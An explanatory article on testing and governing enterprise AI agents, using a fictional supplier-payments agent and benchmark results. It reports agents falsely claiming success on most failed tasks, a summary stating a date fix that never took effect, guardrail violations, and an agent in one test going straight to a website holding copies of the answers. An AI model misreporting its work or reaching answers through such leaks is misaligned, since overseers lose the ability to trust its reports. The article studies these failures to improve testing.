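# Role-Based AI Agents Across Enterprise Systems: Unpredictable Edge Cases and How to Govern Them

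## What role-based agents are, and why the same request can produce different actions

A role-based AI agent is a program that does a job, such as paying suppliers or correcting payroll records, by using a large language model to choose its own steps. Companies connect these agents to the systems their staff already use, such as email, accounting, personnel records and banking. The agent can read and change records in those systems without a person approving each step, and it may act differently on two identical requests. Ordinary business software usually responds to identical requests in the same way, and most methods for approving and auditing software rely on that consistency.

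### The agent loop

An AI agent is a language model running inside a loop. The surrounding software sends the model a block of text called the context, which holds standing instructions, the task and a list of tools. A tool is a function the model can request, such as a search of the supplier register. If the model's reply contains a tool request, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and sends the context back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer or the software reaches a limit, such as the ten rounds Yagubyan (2026) allowed in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*

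Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write one round of the loop as

S → Y → A → O → S′

The state S consists of the goal, the conversation so far, the memory, the available tools and the condition of the outside world. The model uses S to produce an output Y. The software parses Y into an action A, the outside system returns an observation O, and all of this goes into the next state S′. Engineers call the full record of these rounds a trajectory. Even when an agent makes a payment, the model only produces text, and other software moves the money.

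The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* similarly defines agentic systems as ones that rely on language models to plan, decide and act without human intervention. Five partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand, Britain and the United States co-signed the guidance. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer sets the order of the steps in advance. An agent determines its steps during the run, based on what its tools return.

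### Task-based and role-based agents

One origin of the term "role-based agent" is Workday's press release *The Next Generation of Workforce Management is Here* (11 February 2025). Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, described most agents then on the market as task-based, meaning that they follow step-by-step instructions. It said its own role-based agents would have a configurable set of "skills" and could perform hundreds of tasks. The Payroll Agent, for instance, would find and update invalid payroll data, automate audit workflows and recommend fixes.

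A vendor drew this distinction to sell products still in development, and real systems fall at many points between the two types. The distinction still matters for control, because someone approving a task-based agent can read its procedure beforehand, while someone approving a role-based agent has only a job description and a set of tools to review, and the procedure exists only after the run. The term "role-based agent" is unrelated to role-based access control, an older scheme that grants permissions according to a person's job.

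The example from here on is a fictional manufacturing company with an agent that pays suppliers and handles 2,000 invoices each working day. The agent uses four systems: an inbox where suppliers send invoices and questions, a register of suppliers with their bank details, an accounting system that holds orders and past payments, and the bank's payment portal. On an easy invoice, it reads the email, finds the supplier, matches the invoice to an order, records it and schedules the payment. Nobody programmed that sequence, so on another invoice the agent might check past payments first, write to the supplier, or put the invoice on hold.

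### Where the variation comes from

The best-known source is random sampling. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each position it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that the operator can often change. The decoder, the software that selects the token, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a toy refund agent with four candidate tokens, each standing for a whole action, and scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Only the temperature changes between the rows below.

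| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask for clarification | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

If an agent processes 2,000 invoices a day, an action with a 1.9% chance of being chosen for each invoice would occur about 38 times daily. Even at temperature 0.5, the least likely action would still occur once or twice.

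This randomness is repeatable in principle. Computers draw from a pseudo-random generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Two copies of a model with the same seed, software and context will produce the same text. But a company that rents its model from a provider cannot hold all three fixed, and Hydari and Iqbal point out that providers that let customers set a seed may promise only best-effort repeatability.

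Runs can differ even with the temperature set to zero, which providers generally treat as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token every time. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In an example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A model server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which its chips add numbers. Other customers' traffic can therefore change the last digits of the scores. This usually doesn't affect the output, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one the model picks.

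Thinking Machines, an AI company, put the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the team replaced the arithmetic routines with versions whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate trial on a smaller model, the fix increased the time for the same workload from 26 seconds to 42.

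LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported the same default behaviour in SGLang, a widely used open-source model server, and described a deterministic mode. A company that runs its own servers can therefore remove this source of variation, with some trade-offs. The effect mostly remains for a company that rents a model, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still warned against treating temperature zero as reproducible.

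Setting the temperature to zero can also lower performance, and users may not have that option. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested open-weight coding agents on a standard set of software repairs. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of them at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at zero, while Devstral-2 did about equally well at both settings. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested models from three large providers and found that users could not set the temperature of the reasoning models among them.

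Much apparent randomness occurs because the model received different input the second time. The user's words are only a small part of the context it receives. Suppose the payments agent processes an invoice at nine in the morning and a colleague resubmits the identical file at four. By then the supplier may have sent a reminder, someone may have edited the register, and the agent's memory may hold notes from a few hundred other invoices. A search that timed out in the morning may succeed in the afternoon. Fixing the random seed does not prevent these changes, so to repeat the run properly, engineers have to freeze or replay everything the model received, including the results of every tool.

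An agent may also act differently when a request is reworded, even if the meaning stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on five equivalent rewordings of each task. Some models were much more sensitive to rewording than others, and the newest had improved only modestly. Most of the models nevertheless coped well with simulated technical failures. The company using the payments agent can't control this variation in wording because suppliers write the emails, and one may write "please settle the attached" where another writes "payment now due". Vague requests make actions even less consistent. In Yagubyan's tests, which used models that are now fairly old, task ambiguity caused more variation in the details of tool requests than the choice of model did.

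An agent can also start acting differently because of changes that nobody at the company made or noticed. A provider can update the model or the systems that run it, a bank can rename a field in its portal, or the accounting system's vendor can change a date format. The agent may then handle credit notes differently, even though its own code and instructions are the same.

### How one early difference changes every later step

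Each token becomes part of the context for the next, and each tool result becomes part of the context for the next round, so an early difference can grow both within a response and across rounds. Bjarnason and colleagues gave a coding agent the same repair task twice at temperature zero. The two runs matched for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued with a plan to "search for the Paginator class" and the other with a plan to "check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found more of the surrounding code and succeeded.

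The payments agent can also handle the same invoice in different ways. Suppose one arrives from Northgate Packaging. In one run, the agent searches the register for the full name, finds one record and schedules the payment before noon. In another, it searches for "Northgate", finds three records and emails the supplier to ask which company sent the invoice. Neither search was wrong, but the second delays payment until someone answers the email.

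Yagubyan tried to isolate the model's share of this variation by building simulated tools that always return the same result for the same input. Even with these tools, 60% of first divergences fell within the first two steps. The rate of early divergence differs greatly between models. In the question-answering tests of *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a Llama model's runs had diverged by the second step on about half of the tasks, compared with 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5. The first search query largely determined the rest of the run.

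Many of these differences are harmless. Yagubyan compared variation in which tools an agent used, and in what order, with variation in the details it passed to them. Variation in the tools and their order was associated with failure, and agents that kept to a stable sequence got 90.2% of runs right, compared with 61.2% for the others. Variation in the details had no measurable link with failure, but these were mostly differences that a tool with lenient input handling would ignore, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in the next. The finding does not carry over to payments, where the details include the amount and the bank account number. Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations by agents at a simulated customer-service desk.

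### What conventional testing assumes

A conventional test gives a program a fixed input and compares the result with an expected answer. *AgentAssay* (2026) reduces this method to two premises, that the same input yields the same output and that a test either passes or fails. Sampling and numerical differences violate both. A test can pass one day and fail the next with no change to the system, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) observes that developers may then be unable to tell a real defect from random variation or a temporary condition in the environment. In ordinary software, programmers call such tests flaky and repair them. An agent's own behavior varies, however, so a single pass or failure is weak evidence of whether it works.

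It is also hard to write down the correct answers before testing. An input to the payments agent consists of the supplier's wording plus the state of the inbox, the register, the accounts and the memory at that moment. Differences in context and phrasing create far too many possible inputs to list, so a tester can't write an expected answer for each one. Several answers may also be acceptable for the same input. Huo and colleagues describe correctness in agents as "distributional rather than point-valued". Payments are easier to test than most work in this respect, because a tester can often specify the result (one payment, the right amount, the right account) without specifying how the agent gets there. With a disputed invoice, the tester can't specify even a single correct result, since a hold and a part payment might both be defensible.

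Testers also use coverage tools to measure what percentage of a program's statements and branches their tests have run. A conventional program has a finite number of both. The code of an agent loop can be short enough for a handful of tests to run every line, but testers would learn almost nothing from that 100% coverage, because the choices that matter happen in generated text. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations only 20 tokens long. Most are gibberish, but sampling can produce a great many sensible ones, and every tool result makes more possible. Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted standard for when a set of agent tests is large enough.

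The fourth assumption, so common that test plans seldom state it, is that behaviour changes only when the code does. Companies therefore rerun their tests at each release but not in between. However, unannounced updates to models and tools can also change behaviour. An approval based on test results from March may no longer apply in June, even if the company has not changed its own code.

Ordinary testing is still useful, because most of an agent is conventional software: the connectors to the four systems, the parser that reads tool requests, and the checks on permissions and amounts. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), by a team from BMW and Amazon Web Services, reports that tests of deterministic components work just as they do elsewhere in software engineering. To test the parts that involve the model, the team replaces it with a mock,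 a stand-in that returns scripted replies.

A tester of the payments agent could script the mock to request a payment of ten million euros, or a change to a supplier's bank details, and confirm that the surrounding software refuses. The test gives the same result every time. It can't show how often the real model would make such a request, but that hardly matters for a hard limit, which has to hold whatever the model produces. Hydari and Iqbal recommend fixed seeds and temperature zero as diagnostic controls, for working out whether a change in behaviour came from the instructions, the tools or the model version, and for replaying incidents.

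### Random errors and stable errors

People call an agent unpredictable for two largely unrelated reasons: its behavior varies between runs, or it makes the same error every time in a situation nobody had thought of. Rabanser and colleagues point out that two agents can have the same success rate even if one always fails on the same few tasks and the other fails at random.

Suppose the payments agent gets 20 of its 2,000 daily invoices wrong, or 1%. The daily reports would look the same whether these errors were random or stable. If they are random, any invoice has a 1% chance of going wrong, and a second attempt would very probably succeed. If they are stable, the agent gets the same kind of invoice wrong every time. For example, it might misread every invoice that combines a credit note with a foreign currency, with 20 such invoices arriving each day.

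Suppose the company now processes every invoice twice, as a dry run, and pays only when the two results agree. If the random errors are fully independent, both runs will be wrong on about one invoice in 10,000, or roughly one a week. The check misses the stable errors, because both runs produce the same wrong payment 20 times a day. The company can catch a stable error by testing an invoice chosen because it is unlike the others. Once the company knows about the error, a simple rule can send every such invoice to a clerk. No comparable rule exists for random errors, because they aren't tied to any category of invoice.

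A high consistency score does not mean that an agent is correct. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Agreement between an agent's repeated answers helps predict whether they are right, but it still misses many repeated mistakes. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* reports results of 0.62 to 0.78 for this prediction, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

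An unforeseen combination of circumstances often makes an error more likely, while chance determines whether it occurs in a given run. For example, the agent might mishandle the awkward foreign credit notes seven times in ten but ordinary invoices almost never. Repeated tests will expose this kind of error as long as the test set includes such a credit note.

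## How unforeseen cases arise when an agent works across several systems

Most edge cases in company systems arise from combinations of ordinary conditions. For example, the payments agent may mishandle an invoice that combines a credit note with a foreign currency, even though both are common. A tester would have thought of each condition separately, but there are too many combinations to anticipate them all.

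Suppose 20 such conditions can affect an invoice, such as a duplicate supplier record, a recent change of bank or a part delivery, and each affects 5% of invoices independently of the others. A tester can cover the 20 conditions one at a time, and perhaps the 190 pairs, but there are 1,140 combinations of three. At 2,000 invoices a day, any particular combination of three appears about once every four working days, but about 150 invoices a day will have three or more conditions.

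Each system the agent connects to has its own names, copies of facts and rules, so each adds conditions the agent must handle. A clerk who has worked at the organization for years knows which copy of a fact to trust, but the agent has only its instructions and what its tools return.

### Lookalike records and stale copies

People refer to customers and suppliers by name, but software identifies them by an internal number. An agent has to match the name to the number, and it can choose the wrong record when names are similar. When the payments agent searched for "Northgate" and found three records, it asked the supplier which was right. If it had used the first record, every later step would have run without errors but for the wrong company.

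Even reference numbers can be ambiguous. *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak et al., 2026), which presents a set of simulated office tasks from the software company ServiceNow, describes an agent that had to draft a help article about a VPN failure and link it to incident INC0000004. Two client organisations each had an incident with that number, and the lookup tool returned the wrong one. The incident's description, status and assigned employee all conflicted with the request, but the agent linked the article to it anyway. One more search would have found the right incident. The agent also published the article instead of saving a draft, because "published" was the tool's default setting.

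Stale copies cause a different error, in which the agent finds the right company but reads an old fact about it. A supplier's bank account number may appear in the register, in past payment records and on every invoice. When the supplier changes banks, someone updates the register but not the other copies. The old number still passes a format check. The agent also can't simply trust the newest copy, because the latest message about a supplier's bank details may come from a fraudster.

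### Rules and facts the agent does not look for

Companies keep many of their rules outside the system where the work happens. An email from January might require a second signature on all invoices from one supplier. An agent that has just matched an invoice to an order has no obvious reason to search the inbox for such a rule.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) includes an example in which the agent must create a task from the facilities team's latest unread email about a fire drill. Two emails from the same team are newer than the correct one and look suitable, but their text marks one as a draft and the other as superseded. A company policy spreadsheet forbids acting on either kind. The request tells the agent to consult that spreadsheet, but many real requests would not include that instruction.

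An agent can miss a fact that is one link away from the record it checks. An invoice may be linked to an order, the order to a supplier, and the supplier to its parent company. If the legal department has frozen payments to the parent, the supplier's own record may still look normal. The agent's query is valid and returns a correct result, so the agent gets no error message, even though it also needed to check the parent company.

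### The Meridian Corp task

Zapier sells software that connects business applications, and AutomationBench is its test of agents that work across them. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* includes a sample task that combines all four problems. A colleague announces that the company has closed the "Meridian Corp Platform Deal". The agent must mark the deal as won and notify the team specified by the company's routing policy. The colleague also asks it to confirm the customer's tier, convert currencies if needed and check for open support escalations.

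The agent first has to find the deal. The sales database lists three Platform Deals, with Meridian Corp (€120,000), Meridian Solutions ($150,000) and Meridian Corporation ($95,000). "Corp" is the usual abbreviation of "Corporation", so an agent that matches names carelessly could easily pick the Meridian Corporation deal.

The next step is to calculate the deal's value in dollars. A spreadsheet lists two exchange rates, 1.10 dated 10 January and 1.30 dated 25 January. The newer rate applies, so the deal is worth $156,000 rather than the $132,000 the older rate would give. The customer's tier also appears twice, as Mid-Market in a December row and as Enterprise in a January row.

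The agent has to find the routing policy in an email. Notices about Enterprise customers go to the executive team, those about Mid-Market customers go to the vice-president of sales, and those about small businesses go to a third mailbox. The support escalation team must also receive the notice if the customer has an open escalation rated Critical or High. Meridian Corp has a Critical case, but it is on the parent company's account.

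When the agent stops, a program runs six checks on the records. The Meridian Corp deal must be marked as won. The executive team and the support escalation team must each have an email giving the deal's name, $156,000 and the Enterprise tier. The other three checks confirm that no notice went to the vice-president of sales, the small-business team or the general sales mailbox.

| Wrong turn | What the agent then does | Checks that fail |
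|---|---|---|
| Picks Meridian Corporation | Closes the $95,000 deal and reports it | Deal marked as won; both required emails |
| Uses the 10 January exchange rate | Reports $132,000 | Both required emails |
| Uses the December tier | Writes to the vice-president of sales as if the customer were Mid-Market | Both required emails; no notice to the vice-president |
| Uses the tier of a lookalike customer | Writes to the small-business team | Both required emails; no notice to that team |
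| Never finds the routing policy | Writes only to the general sales mailbox | Both required emails; no notice to that mailbox |
| Looks for escalations only on Meridian Corp's own account | Leaves out the support escalation team | Email to that team |

An agent that makes only the last mistake passes five of the six checks but still fails the task. EvalScope's *AutomationBench*, a guide to running the public tasks, reproduces more of the instructions. They tell the agent to make reasonable assumptions and not to ask clarifying questions, whereas a new employee might well have asked which Meridian the colleague meant. They also list the candidate mailboxes, so an agent that never finds the policy can still choose among several plausible addresses.

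None of the six published checks covers the other two deals, so an agent that marked all three Meridian deals as won and sent the correct emails would pass. This example shows that the people who write the checks can miss combinations too.

### Sequences that stop half done

Within a single database, a program can group several changes into a transaction, so that all of them take effect or none do. The payments agent can't do this across the company's accounting system and the bank's portal, because they are separate systems run by separate organisations. Suppose the agent schedules a payment, but the accounting system times out before recording it. The bank has the payment, but the accounts still show the invoice as unpaid. The next morning, another run of the agent finds the invoice and pays it again. Someone then has to ask the supplier for a refund, even though each system worked as designed.

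An agent can also leave a sequence unfinished without any technical failure. In another example from Malay and colleagues, an agent had to link a help article to a customer's case and assign the case to an employee. It restored the retired article, created the missing support team, added the employee and made the link. But it did not change the case's status to "pending", which company policy required after any such link, so the case still appeared as new. Shepard and Salimans found that models given a list, such as twelve emails or eight sales leads, often processed only some of the items and then wrote a summary as if they had finished.

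An early mistake can spoil work that is otherwise correct. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 23 real open-source business applications, which they operated through a web browser. In one task, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to bill a client company, Arcturus Digital. It filled in the contact person's name on the customer form, and the accounting application saved the customer as an individual, Elena Vasquez. The agent then attached two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to that record. A balance report showed both names beside the expected $55,000, and the agent treated this as confirmation. The mistake on the form caused five checks to fail and lost the agent 10 of the task's 33 points.

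Long tasks are fragile even without such chains. Shi and colleagues calculate that an agent with a 95% chance of passing each of 12 independent checks will pass all 12 only 54% of the time (0.95¹²). In practice the checks are not independent. Artificial Analysis, a model-testing company, ran the ServiceNow tasks itself and reported in *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 passed 79% of individual checks and 51% of whole tasks in July 2026. The tasks have 5.3 checks on average, so if failures were independent, the model would have passed only about 30% of whole tasks. The actual figure of 51% suggests that failures cluster, as they did in the Arcturus case. A reviewer can use this by first checking the records that many others depend on, such as the customer record.

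### False reports of success

An agent might not report any of these errors to the company. Shepard and Salimans examined the tasks that three leading models failed in spring 2026. Claude Opus had reported success on 72% of the tasks it failed, Gemini on 91% and GPT-5.4 on 84%.

Given these percentages, most of the models' success reports were false. Opus completed 9.9% of all tasks correctly and wrongly reported success on about 65% (72% of the 90.1% it failed). Even if it also reported success on every task it got right, only about 13% of its success reports would be true. The same calculation gives about 10% for Gemini and 9% for GPT-5.4. These models are now several generations old, and the tasks were exceptionally hard. Zapier was still quoting the original three percentages in December 2026, with none for newer models.

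An expense claim described by Shi and colleagues shows how an agent can produce a false report. The agent had to enter a bill dated 20 March. At step 124, it noticed that the bill was recorded as 19 March and planned to correct the date, but it never checked whether the correction had worked. By step 165, it had recorded the payment and ticked off the bill on its to-do list. At step 210, its final summary gave the date as 20 March, although the record still showed 19 March. Shi and colleagues suggest that the agent based its summary more on its plan than on what it had observed.

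The final message of an agent's run is generated text and is not guaranteed to match the database. A payments manager who reads the agent's daily summary is reading a prediction of what a correct summary would contain. It may well be accurate, but the manager has to check the records to find out. Asking the agent whether it is sure helps only if the agent reads the records again.

### How quickly the scores rose

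AutomationBench has 600 public tasks and a larger private set, which Zapier uses for its rankings. The tasks cover six kinds of office work and 47 simulated applications. In each task, the agent receives one request, has up to 50 steps and must find which of about 500 operations to use. Grading depends only on the final records, and some checks test for things that should not have happened, so an agent can't pass by emailing everyone in the company.

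At launch in April 2026, every model scored below 10%. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 9.9%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 9.6% and GPT-5.4 with 7.6%. The top two mostly solved different tasks, with Gemini failing 71% of the tasks that Opus solved. Chance may explain some of the difference, since these were single runs. Still, a company that switched from one to the other would have replaced many of its old failures with new ones.

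By early December 2026, Zapier listed much higher scores.

| Type of work | Best model | Tasks fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Gemini 4 Neon | 68% |
| Operations | Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon | 68% |
| Finance | Gemini 4 Neon | 65% |
| Sales | Gemini 4 Neon | 59% |
| Support | Gemini 4 Carbon | 46% |
| Human resources | GPT-6.2 Astra | 43% |

The comparison slightly favors the newer models, because the April scores are for one model across all six areas and the December scores are for the best model in each. The improvement is still very large for less than eight months.

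Zapier made the tasks hard on purpose, so none of these percentages is an error rate for live use. Shepard and Salimans started from workflows that customers had found difficult to set up and used language models to turn them into fictional tasks. They made tasks that were too easy harder by adding irrelevant records, similar names, hidden information or rules that override other rules. ServiceNow's team also discarded trivial tasks. On a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97%. Small models also scored around 80–100% on the hard tasks when the testers told them which operations to use and gave clues about the details. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working out what to do and where to look.

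A company's error rate could fall almost anywhere between these results, depending on how tidy its records are and how much of its work is routine. The simulations also leave out some difficulties of real offices. Each AutomationBench task starts with a fresh copy of a small simulated company, and no colleagues edit the same records during the run.

### Objectives and broken rules

A pass-or-fail score doesn't show whether an agent left something undone or did something harmful. Artificial Analysis separates the two in its own version of the test, which uses Zapier's 657 private tasks and nearly 12,000 checks. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* defines an objective as a condition the agent must make true, and a guardrail as a condition that is true at the start and that the agent must not break. In the Meridian task, marking the deal as won is an objective, and sending nothing to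 the small-business team is a guardrail.

If a task has n objectives, and the agent completes c of them and breaks v guardrails, its score is

c / n if v = 0, and 0 if v ≥ 1

The overall score is the average across all tasks. An agent that completes every objective in a task but breaks one guardrail scores zero for that task. This rule suits payments, where paying the right supplier does not make up for also paying the wrong one.

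Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reports that every model tested as of July 2026 broke rules, with averages ranging from 0.46 violations per task for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 1.26 for Qwen3.7 Plus. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.55 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.66. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 48.6%, and completed 73% of its objectives. Finance was the hardest area, with agents completing only about a third of its objectives across all the models tested.

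Later that year GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5%, but Artificial Analysis found that it met every objective without a violation on only 41.6% of tasks. In late November, Gemini 4 Neon ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, completing about 94% of objectives and scoring 79.3%.

Of the roughly 21 points that Gemini 4 Neon lost, unfinished objectives account for about 6 and broken rules for about 15. If the model completed the same share of objectives on tasks with and without a violation, then 94% × (1 − r) = 79.3%, where r is the share of tasks with at least one violation, so r is about 16%. The same estimate for Claude Fable 5 in July is 33%. Between July and November, the leading model's share of unfinished objectives fell from 27% to 6%, while the estimated share of tasks with a broken rule only halved. The comparison is rough, since the models come from two companies and the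 July model handed about 18% of its tasks to an older one, but it suggests that agents have improved faster at finishing work than at avoiding damage along the way.

A low violation count does not show that an agent is safe. Gemma 3 27B, a small and fairly old model, averaged 0.00 violations per task, probably because it changed very little. Every guardrail holds until an agent breaks it. A more capable agent makes more changes, so it has more opportunities to break one.

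### Whether better models will remove the problem

The case for waiting for better models is stronger than it was in the spring. Finance was the hardest area in July, but in December the best model completed 65% of finance tasks fully correctly. Models have become much better at comparing dates, telling similar names apart and finding a policy in an inbox. A company that ruled out agents because of the April scores has reason to reconsider.

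Progress has been less steady on EnterpriseOps-Gym, where the best score rose from 37.4% in March to 51% in July, partly under a different test set-up. In early December the best result in Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark* was still 51.1%, from the same model as in July, although the company had also tested some GPT-6.2 models by then. The agents in the original study did worst on company policy in the areas with the most rules. In IT service management, they passed 30% of policy checks, compared with 54% of checks on the main task. The study also included 30 impossible tasks, such as requests that company policy forbade, and the best model declined them without side effects only 54% of the time.

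This plateau may be partly due to the test. In one personnel task from Malay and colleagues, the agent is told that an employee's problem is solved and that it must "wrap up" the case. To match the reference answer, it has to change a pending approval to "approved". Many auditors would object to an agent doing this on its own initiative, yet a cautious model that left the approval alone would fail. Experts can disagree about the correct action in an unusual case, and making the model more capable doesn't resolve that disagreement.

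In May 2026, the best agent on SaaS-Bench fully completed only 3.8% of the tasks. That result came from GPT-5.4, so it is weak evidence about current models.

A better model also can't use information that is missing from the records. In the Meridian task, the exact name, the dates, the policy email and the link to the parent account determine one right answer. Real records often don't. Two entries for a supplier may have the same date but different bank accounts, or the rule about a second signature may be known only to someone who is on holiday. A stronger model may be better at noticing the conflict, but it would still be guessing if it chose between the two accounts.

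Companies also give better models more to do. If the payments agent becomes reliable with domestic invoices, the company will probably add foreign subsidiaries, tax records and supplier contracts, each with its own names, copies and rules. Shepard and Salimans expect gaps that matter to real businesses to remain even after models master the current tasks. Better models will probably make each kind of error rarer, but the number of errors a company sees also depends on how many systems it connects and how many cases it sends through them.

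## How to test an agent whose behaviour varies

A single test run can't show how often an agent gets a task right, or whether its mistakes are random or consistent. Testers therefore run each task several times, first under identical conditions and then under changed ones, and compare the final records. The eight steps are building an isolated copy of the systems, setting the same starting records for every run, writing checks on the final records, repeating each task, rewording the request, renaming and reordering the fields, injecting faults, and examining the failed runs.

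### An isolated copy with fixed records

To test the payments agent, the company needs isolated stand-ins for the inbox, the supplier register, the accounting system and the bank's portal that accept the same requests as the originals. Isolation keeps test payments from reaching real suppliers. Giving each run its own set of stand-ins also makes runs comparable, because if one run edits a supplier's bank details in a shared register, the next run faces a different task.

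ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test framework, automates this step. According to Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, the framework starts new copies of the simulated business systems for every attempt and loads the same records into them. When the agent stops, it collects the changed records and shuts the copies down, even if the run failed. The attempts share nothing, so testers can run many at once.

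An agent may also need information from a person, such as a supplier's answer to a question. In ThinkingBox, a second language model plays the customer and gives out private details only if the agent asks for them. A simulated person can add variation to the results. To limit this in another test, STATE-Bench, Microsoft wrote exhaustive rules for each simulated customer. Microsoft's *Introducing STATE-Bench* puts the remaining variance from the simulated customers at about 1%.

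The starting records should be as untidy as the real ones, with duplicate suppliers, outdated bank details and policies buried in old emails, but they should not contain the answers. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website for the study by Rabanser and colleagues, describes an audit that found three leaks in one of their tests. The agent had access to a folder of correct answers, a file path revealed which public test it was taking, and in many runs it went straight to a website with a copy of the answers. A company could make the same mistake by saving its expected results on a shared drive that the agent can search.

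### Checks on the final records

Microsoft illustrates the next step with a hotel booking. A guest asks a travel support agent for a quiet room. The agent looks up the reservation and tells the guest that it has added the request, but the special-requests field is still empty. Someone grading only the conversation might pass this run, and the guest would discover the failure at check-in.

A test that requires a fixed sequence of tool requests would reject some correct runs and could accept wrong ones. For example, a test might require the agent to get the booking, get the customer's profile, modify the booking and update the support ticket, in that order. It would reject a run in which the agent read the ticket first, skipped the unnecessary profile lookup or repeated a search after a temporary error, even if the guest still got the right booking. It could accept a wrong run because it compares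 only the names of the tools and ignores what the agent wrote with them.

ThinkingBox checks the records instead. The booking must contain the quiet-room request, and the ticket must be marked as solved with the correct resolution. Any sequence of steps that produces those records passes. The software also computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, for the whole final database and compares it with the hash of the expected database. If the agent changed someone else's booking, the hashes differ and the run fails. This method would also have caught an agent that closed all three Meridian deals.

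For the payments agent, a tester could require exactly one new payment, for the right amount and to the right account. The tester could also check that the agent left the supplier register unchanged and emailed nobody else. The order of steps matters only if a rule requires it, such as a rule that someone must confirm new bank details before any payment. The tester can then check for that step alone.

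*Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026), which also uses the ThinkingBox tasks, points out that strict comparison fails a correct decision if the agent records it with nonstandard field values. Testers can reduce such false failures by excluding free-text notes from the comparison. Where wording matters, ThinkingBox uses another language model to answer a narrow question, such as whether the reply tells the guest that a quiet room is not guaranteed. These automated judges vary too. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, a model graded the same recorded runs three times, and the overall score moved by up to 1.9 percentage points.

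The expected answers can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used two public tests. One of them, τ-bench, simulates a customer-service desk, and 24 of its 50 airline tasks had errors, so they kept only the other 26. Before a company counts an agent's failures, it should have an experienced clerk work through the tasks without seeing the expected answers.

### What repeated runs reveal

Once the copy and the checks are in place, the tester runs each task several times without changing anything. This often shows that an agent that completes a task once can't do so reliably, the finding behind the title of *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the August paper that introduced ThinkingBox. For that paper, Microsoft and the data company Toloka wrote 507 tasks in five business domains: retail, car insurance, travel, a digital bank and consulting. They ran 12 models 20 times on every task.

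| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1: average success on a single attempt | 65.36% | 37.91% | 37.66% |
| pass@20: tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts | 91.12% | 70.02% | 84.22% |
| pass^20: tasks solved in all 20 attempts | 25.25% | 13.81% | 3.16% |

GPT-5.4, which had the best average, passed 128 tasks on every run, failed 45 on every run, and had mixed results on the other 334, about two thirds of the total. A single run would have wrongly classified each of those 334 as either solved or unsolved.

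Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 have similar pass@1 scores, but Kimi solved more tasks at least once, while Opus had over four times as many tasks that it solved on every attempt. Kimi might suit a programmer who can discard bad drafts, but a company paying suppliers should prefer Opus because a wrong payment is harder to undo. Results also vary by domain. GPT-5.2 scored 70% on retail and 22% on car insurance, so a company needs results for its own kind of work. All these models are now several generations old, and current ones would probably score much higher.

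Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency by running 15 models five times on each of the 26 airline tasks and each task in GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files. They set the temperature to zero where the provider allowed it. Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is a task's success rate. Four passes in five give p = 0.8 and a score of 0.36, three in five give 0.04, and five passes or five failures give 1. An agent that passes one task five times, another four times and a third never has an average of (1 + 0.36 + 1) / 3, or 0.79.

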